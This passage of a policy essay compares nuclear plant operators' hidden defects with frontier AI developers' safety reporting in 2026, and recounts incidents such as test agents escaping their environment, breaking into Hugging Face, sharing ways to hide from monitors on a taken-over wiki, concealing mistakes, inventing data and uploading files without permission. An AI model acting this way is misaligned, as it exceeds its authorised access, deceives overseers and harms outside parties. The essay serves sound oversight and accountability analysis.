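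In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson similarly found that nursing teams with more open leaders had more recorded drug errors, which she attributed to their readiness to discuss mistakes. Eight units are too few to be conclusive. A nuclear plant that reports many events may also be learning from them. An earlier study that Nichols and colleagues summarise linked more event reports in 1982 to fewer scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) in 1985–87, but it had only 48 observations and used a method they called highly unstable.

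The NRC tried leniency with whole companies in the late 1990s, when it eased penalties for operators that found and reported old departures from their plants' approved designs. Vermont Yankee alone reported 42 between 1996 and 1999. Public Citizen's *Regulations Violated at Nuclear Reactors Across Country* criticized the policy as an amnesty and pointed out that the utilities had not identified the design problems behind several recent shutdowns, which had come to light through events at the plants or whistleblowers' allegations. Public Citizen was right to distrust voluntary searches, but the utilities had also missed or ignored those problems under the old penalties, which was a reason to try something different.

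Leniency probably works better for individuals than for companies. A controller who reports a mistake under the Danish law avoids most of the personal consequences, but an operator that reports a deep crack still has to shut its reactor, even if it escapes a fine. People who expect leniency may also take less care. Reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment, rather than for the original fault, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

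Changing who pays for inspections could also help. GE and Hitachi altered records for TEPCO partly because it was their customer. In a randomised trial in India published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, instead of letting factories choose and pay their own auditors. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Nuclear inspections can involve the same conflict of interest, although the inside of a reactor is harder to recheck than pollution.

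### The concealments nobody has found

The 14 cases in the table are all concealments that were discovered, so they cannot show how common concealment is. Nobody has counted how many operators faced the same temptation and told the truth, or how many lied and were never caught.

The average length of known concealments is also biased downward, because it leaves out those still hidden. If a secret had a 5 percent chance of coming out each year, about 60 percent of secrets would still be hidden after ten years. The recent concealments we know of are therefore more likely to be short ones, such as Kori's.

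Half of the cases are Japanese, which may reflect Japan's unusually thorough searches of old records as much as any unusual dishonesty. No other country in the table ordered all its operators to question staff and look back over decades. The motives are also uncertain, because much of what is known about them comes from the people and companies that concealed the problems.

Public counts of incidents do not show how much operators conceal. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, French operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but few or none appear in the database of the international severity scale. The French regulator still knows about the significant ones, so their absence from the database is not evidence that operators hid them. An undiscovered defect does not imply a lie either. The Union of Concerned Scientists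 told the NRC that operators frequently miss hidden faults without intending to deceive.

A regulator could get a better estimate by measuring randomly chosen components itself and comparing the results with the operator's records. That would give a rate of false entries for cracks, valve settings and anything else that stays in place. It would not detect an event like the one at Shika, where staff put the control rods back within 15 minutes and no visible trace remained in the reactor itself.

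## What AI developers have disclosed about their own safety failures

AI systems leave a much fuller record of their failures than the reactor at Shika did, since the developer's computers log what a model writes and does during a test. But the developer holds those logs, so outsiders still depend mainly on what it reports about itself. Frontier AI developers have published several detailed self-reports since July 2026. Some were prompt and candid, others came late, and in one case people familiar with the matter have alleged that company officials deliberately kept quiet.

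### What developers publish

When a frontier AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes its tests and their results. Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for misalignment, which means behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. Some developers also write risk reports, which estimate how likely their models are to cause severe harm, based on test results and descriptions of safeguards. Incident notices describe particular failures.

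AI developers choose the tests in their system cards and run most of them themselves, but they sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor because its written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Within a week, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited that finding in a letter asking why OpenAI had released the model. The admission deserves more trust than the favourable comparison because OpenAI had nothing to gain from inventing the problem.

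### What the law requires

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
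| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days | The public |

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that SB 53 also makes AI companies with revenue above $500 million disclose how they assess certain extreme risks, such as a model escaping human control. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report such deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a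 test designed to provoke it. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the code of practice that sets out how to comply. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the code's deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so, like the American rules for nuclear plants, they depend on the company noticing a problem and admitting that it noticed.

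No US federal law generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it if nobody has lost data, money or anything else the law protects. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to close this gap, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

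OpenAI had a written policy for the laws that did apply, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company published it on 28 May to explain how its safety practices fitted California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the evidence the company may use to assess risk. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of a serious incident two days before the company published the framework.

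### The warning signs before July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that described what its staff had known beforehand.

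On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents access the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

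A third warning came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. They told the software's maker the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

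OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not recognised the message board or its significance in early July. It conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI describes a failure to connect facts that different people held, much like the one at Davis-Besse. Its account does not suggest that anyone hid the warnings, but no outsider has checked what the company's leaders knew.

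OpenAI's ignorance was partly avoidable. It already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### From Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's report

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

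On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened.

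If these dates are right, OpenAI disclosed the breach about a day after learning of it, faster than almost any operator in the nuclear cases. But it had little chance of keeping the breach secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle an incident that nobody else could trace.

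The announcement did not say what data OpenAI's agents had accessed, how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems or which software they had exploited, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies also gave different accounts of how the agents got in. OpenAI was still investigating and promised to publish more. At a security conference in early August, it disclosed the message board and said the trouble had begun in May.

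In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, state attorneys general asked for all material on any previous unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model. That month OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI probably would not have publicised the delay if it only wanted to protect its image.

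OpenAI's report of 26 August filled many of the gaps, but Forlini found that it still left out the agents' exact instructions. It contained no computer code, unlike the report Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier, and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the conference. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the instructions.

Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent OpenAI a longer list of questions on 10 August and found its 31 August reply insufficient. OpenAI did not tell him how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or how often in the past year they had acted outside their authorised limits. It also did not address reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. In a footnote, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing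 or counting them.

Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because publishing working attack code could help criminals and the raw logs Casar wanted might contain other companies' data. Disclosing the number of earlier escapes would have endangered nobody, though OpenAI may not have finished counting them.

### What the outside researchers could examine

OpenAI had also invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's own account, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. Casar complained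 that the incident was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested.

OpenAI set the scope of the study, allowing the researchers to look only at events from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The study therefore excluded the events of May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the warning signs, and those of 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own computer systems. It also excluded OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. As a result, the study provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost no evidence of who at OpenAI knew about it.

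The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published study except a general description of its scope and terms. The researchers wrote that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

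Critics thought the terms ruled out a truly independent inquiry. Nolan quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as arguing that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the study to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has destroyed the wreckage and investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages.

Wijk and colleagues partly agreed with Krueger but stood by their conclusions. They disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. INPO, the American nuclear industry's peer review body, gave a similar reason for keeping its reviews private. But METR published its findings, so readers can at least judge them with this pressure in mind.

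### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026 a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective revealed that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, an almost abandoned German website for programmers. The agents used it to share answers to test questions, ways around restrictions and advice on hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

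The agents first wrote to the site on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts there and about 1,000 more on other sites. Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would, appeared in the site's records on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the activity and ended it. That is the most natural reading, though the timing could be a coincidence.

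OpenAI first mentioned the wiki publicly on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. If the June visitors were staff who understood what they saw, somebody at the company had by then known about it for almost 11 weeks.

The evidence that this silence was deliberate comes from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some within the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that breach.

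OpenAI later gave another reason for its silence. It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and published its findings in papers and system cards, but it handled a break-in at another company through its normal procedure for security incidents. It acknowledged that this distinction no longer worked well because misalignment had begun to affect the outside world in new ways. It did not immediately explain what it had known about the wiki or why it had waited, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

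Its explanation is plausible, though limited. Nobody appears to have lost data or money, and The Next Web judged that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts did not clearly fit any category in the EU code. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He is probably right about the wiki. It is less clear whether California's law covers the Hugging Face breach, because some of the agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions during a test of hacking, not of deception.

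But OpenAI's explanation does not account for its reply to Casar, who had asked how often its models reached the internet without permission. OpenAI replied four days before the wiki story broke. If Reuters' sources are right, some officials already knew about the wiki by then, and the reply left it out.

Whether OpenAI concealed the wiki incident depends on what the officials intended and when the company told the European authorities, and outsiders know neither. The only evidence of intent so far comes from anonymous sources. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived. If OpenAI sent the report in June or July, it had informed a regulator and kept only the public waiting. Present evidence shows that OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks without disclosing it publicly. The allegation that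 it meant to hide the incident is serious but unproven.

Soon afterwards, TechSpot relayed a Reuters report that investigators had found unauthorised messages between agents on more than ten other websites. Most of this activity was closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI replied that its own wider review had found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September, Blumenthal asked the company when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites and why it had not disclosed this.

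### Six more incidents and a set of deadlines

OpenAI published reports on six further incidents on 16 September, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions to ignore its developer's messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
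- A model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up a company's earnings when it couldn't find the real figures.
- In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software store to swap requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

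OpenAI volunteered these cases while under heavy political pressure, and several of them are embarrassing. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months, but the earliest upload was almost a year old. Staff may not have known about it until they searched old logs, but if they noticed it in October, the report was about 11 months late.

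The same document introduced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, have no fixed deadline. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their request for disclosure is overruled.

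Six business days is shorter than the 15 days California allows for most incidents, though 12 business days is slightly longer. The framework also covers misbehaviour that harms nobody, which the law mostly doesn't cover. But the promise is voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide which track each case goes on. The slow track would probably also have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, as it did in July.

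Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard, and hoped the framework would inform regulation. OpenAI had already asked Congress to require developers to give written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A binding rule would suit a company that has begun to disclose such cases, since its competitors would have to do the same.

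### Anthropic's intrusions and METR's review

Anthropic has disclosed a similar failure. While it was testing the cybersecurity skills of its Claude models, some of them broke into three other companies' systems, according to Merken and Scarcella. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that both Anthropic and Meta announced in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had broken into real systems during testing before release. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted these announcements. The two developers may have learned from OpenAI's accident and searched their own records, or they may have already found the break-ins and waited to publish them until OpenAI had taken most of the criticism.

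Anthropic also let an outside group, METR, review a risk report in which it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR published its review on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

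The difference in reasons matters because good safeguards might still work as models become more capable, but a model that is safe only because it is weak won't stay safe as it gets stronger. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would miss this difference.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving them out made the monitoring look better, as selective reporting would, but that alone does not show that Anthropic intended this. A developer can have good reasons to keep details of its monitoring private, since they might help people or models evade it. Anthropic also showed the examples to METR, whose published review warned readers that the public evidence was too favourable.

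### Late and missing reports at Google, xAI and Meta

Other developers have drawn complaints for publishing too little or too late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said it had considered the first release experimental. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise that leading AI companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

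xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for it. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release. In both cases, people could use the model before they could read its test results. No evidence has emerged in either case that the company was hiding a bad result.

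The clearest example of selective reporting concerns performance, not safety. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The ranked version, which Meta's announcement described as experimental, was tuned for conversation and differed from the one released to the public. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the launch. A Meta spokesperson said the company tries out all kinds of custom variants. But a developer that tests many versions and advertises the best score, much as Chubu did with its earthquake simulations, gets a flattering result even if every score is genuine.

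## How far the nuclear record applies to AI developers' safety reports

Nuclear operators could hide defects because they held the evidence about their own plants, and they had a motive because disclosing defects was often expensive. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position. By analogy, some of them will probably conceal a defect at some point, unless their industry differs in a way that prevents it. The nuclear record can't be used to estimate how often this will happen, because it includes only the concealments that were discovered.

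AI developers are in a position closely resembling that of nuclear operators. A developer designs most of its safety tests, runs them and keeps the logs. A delayed release costs it sales, much as an outage costs a utility money. Outsiders mostly read summaries, which can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The gap was small, and it became public because Anthropic had let an outsider see both versions.

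The common objections to drawing on nuclear history for AI policy are good ones against copying nuclear institutions, such as an IAEA for AI, but they matter less for safety reports. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on this history and collected the critics' objections. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are one narrow technology while AI has uses across the economy, and that software is harder to detect than uranium. They add that private companies lead AI development, that AI changes quickly, and that people disagree about its risks. TEPCO's engineers hid cracks because they kept the inspection records and wanted the reactor running again, and neither reason is specific to uranium. Hatz adds that a failed policy can be a useful warning even when two technologies differ, but also cites other scholars' caution that nuclear history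 is a single case with a possibly biased record.

### What makes AI reports less reliable

Most of the utilities in these cases had customers who could not go elsewhere, so a utility lost little business by warning another about a defect. AI developers compete for the same customers, and competition also gives them a respectable reason to withhold evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. That is probably true, and TEPCO had no such reason to conceal the depth of a crack. But readers can't tell whether a developer redacted something to protect a trade secret or to protect its reputation.

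AI developers also have no agreed standard for a defect. The leak test at Fukushima Daiichi had a numerical limit, so investigators could show that staff had hidden a failure. No comparable number exists for deceptive behaviour in a model. Developers set many of their own thresholds, and whether a model has crossed one can be a matter of judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because honest people can disagree about such a question, a dishonest company could pass off concealment as a difference of judgment.

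The results of AI safety tests are open to dispute because a model can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Inspectors of reactor steel don't have this problem. Even researchers who see the data may not agree on what it means. METR found that much of the redacted evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

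### What makes them more reliable

AI developers already publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, admitted that its Astra model was harder to monitor. Some developers also let outsiders publish criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a February report by Anthropic on the risks of automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. By contrast, INPO's equivalent assessments of American nuclear plants stay confidential.

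AI researchers often move between rival companies, and some have explained in public why they left. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its approach to safety. TEPCO's nuclear engineers, by contrast, formed a closed group whose members seldom spoke their minds. But AI staff are not entirely free to speak. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and many employees own shares that bad news could devalue.

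Outsiders can also test a released model, whereas they could not have taken an ultrasound scanner into Fukushima Daiichi. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, as VentureBeat reported. This was a form of peer review that the public could read. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is still using a model internally.

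Others can check how a released model behaves, so AI developers' reports deserve more trust on that subject than the old nuclear reports, but no more, and perhaps less, on what happened during training and internal testing.

### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose an outsider thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of having a serious safety problem, and the developer then publishes a clean report. Suppose also that developers publish clean reports for 95 percent of models without a serious problem. How much the report should reassure the outsider depends on how often developers also publish clean reports for models with serious problems, either because they hide the problems or because they don't know about them.

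In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 200 have a serious problem. Of the 800 sound models, 760 get clean reports. If 60 percent of the flawed models (120) also get clean reports, about 14 percent of the 880 clean reports are wrong.

| Share of serious problems that still yield a clean report | Flawed models with clean reports | Sound models with clean reports | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
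|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 190 | 760 | 20 percent |
| 60 percent | 120 | 760 | 14 percent |
| 20 percent | 40 | 760 | 5 percent |

In the first row the report is worthless, because flawed and sound models get clean reports equally often.

These invented percentages help to separate dishonesty from ignorance. If the developer's tests find half of all serious problems and it conceals a fifth of those it finds, 60 percent of problems yield a clean report. If it concealed nothing, that share would fall only to 50 percent, and the chance of a problem after a clean report would be about 12 percent. If it still concealed a fifth but its tests found 90 percent of problems, the chance would be about 7 percent. In this example, better tests reduce the chance of a problem after a clean report more than perfect honesty does. Honesty would matter more for a developer whose tests already found almost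 everything.

### Which reports deserve more weight

A developer with a sound model seldom announces a serious fault, so an admission is strong evidence. In the 60 percent case, a report of a serious problem raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that one exists from 20 to 67 percent. But the admission is evidence only of the fault it describes, and there may be others. The Soviet report in Vienna disclosed one design flaw and left out another.

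Raw data is harder to make misleading than a summary. The inspection tapes showed that claims in Davis-Besse's letters were false, and the Soviet delegation's measurements revealed what its explanation had omitted. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the full transcripts of its tests, including the model's written reasoning. A developer may have good reasons not to publish these, but it could show them to a few outsiders.

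A test result also deserves more weight if the developer fixed the test in advance. Suppose a flawed model has a 20 percent chance of passing a test each time. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only a passing result, the flawed model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent. The outsider should then lower the estimated probability that the model is flawed to only about 14 percent, rather than the 5 percent that a single honest run would justify. Chubu similarly chose among thousands of simulated earthquakes. A developer could rule this out by telling an outsider beforehand which test it will run, how many times, and what counts as a pass.

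### Protecting whistleblowers

A fair test of any remedy is which of the nuclear concealments it would have caught. Protection for whistleblowers would probably have shortened the one at Hamaoka, where employees objected for years and senior managers dismissed them. It would also have helped Kei Sugaoka, whose name the ministry passed to TEPCO. It would have done less at Shika, where those who knew included the managers who chose to keep quiet. Legal protection is also not always enough. American law had protected nuclear whistleblowers since 1978, yet the Davis-Besse engineer who doubted the letters to the NRC took his doubts to colleagues rather than to the agency.

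California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect anyone who raises concerns in good faith. It also offers an anonymous reporting line and tells employees they may report to government agencies. It names the federal labour, employment and securities regulators and California's attorney general, none of which specialises in AI safety. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and such internal channels can fail, as Chubu's helpline did. OpenAI's policy was nonetheless the most comprehensive of those available when AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, compared them. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by then.

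### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. That is an improvement on the terms of METR's October review, as described in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic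 could have blocked that review altogether, though it made no redactions. When Anthropic redacted heavily in November, METR had the right to tell readers so and to say which findings depended on the missing evidence.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts its team at six people.
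- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

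The conditions are tighter than Altman's promise suggested. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

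NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

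An evaluator free to read files at Chubu could have found the contractors' reports that recorded swapped earthquake waves, and one at Davis-Besse could have watched the tapes. The rule on conversations is more worrying than the redactions, because under Apollo's terms a Chubu employee might have been unable to reveal the false method without the company knowing. An evaluator on site could also still miss a problem, as the NRC missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse despite having a resident inspector there.

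Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that several developers give it access to their models and credits for using them. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can only publish, whereas the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. But publishing has some value, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic in its reviews on points where the company would presumably have preferred agreement.

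### What audits could and could not rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier AI. The second, its near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and makes them rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

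An auditor at the first level might well have accepted TEPCO's Japanese inspection reports. An auditor at the second level would have had a better chance at Davis-Besse, where asking for complete tapes was the decisive step. A well-prepared fraud like Chubu's could still deceive both. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, and they urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. GE and Hitachi altered records for TEPCO, which shows why this independence matters. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, but Brundage and colleagues are candid about what audits can't yet do.

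Williams and Scurrell (2026) go further in *The Watchtower Imperative* and argue that developers' own testing can never ensure safety. They write that companies design tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that testers, who are mostly technical professionals, overlook dangers to children and the elderly. They cite aviation as an industry that refuses to let manufacturers vouch for themselves, but Barkett and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX weakens that precedent. Before two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work that the American regulator nominally oversaw.

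### Sharing incidents and forgiving prompt reports

Confidential sharing between companies would have helped most at Shika and Chernobyl, where staff had no warning of similar events at other plants. It would not have stopped anyone from deceiving a regulator. If OpenAI had told its rivals in May 2026 that its agents were leaving messages for one another, Anthropic and Meta could have checked their own tests sooner.

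The first attempts in AI go through an intermediary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which confidential facts could appear in the public report. This is close to INPO's peer review with a public summary added. The companies' control over confidential facts limits how far the public report could expose any one of them.

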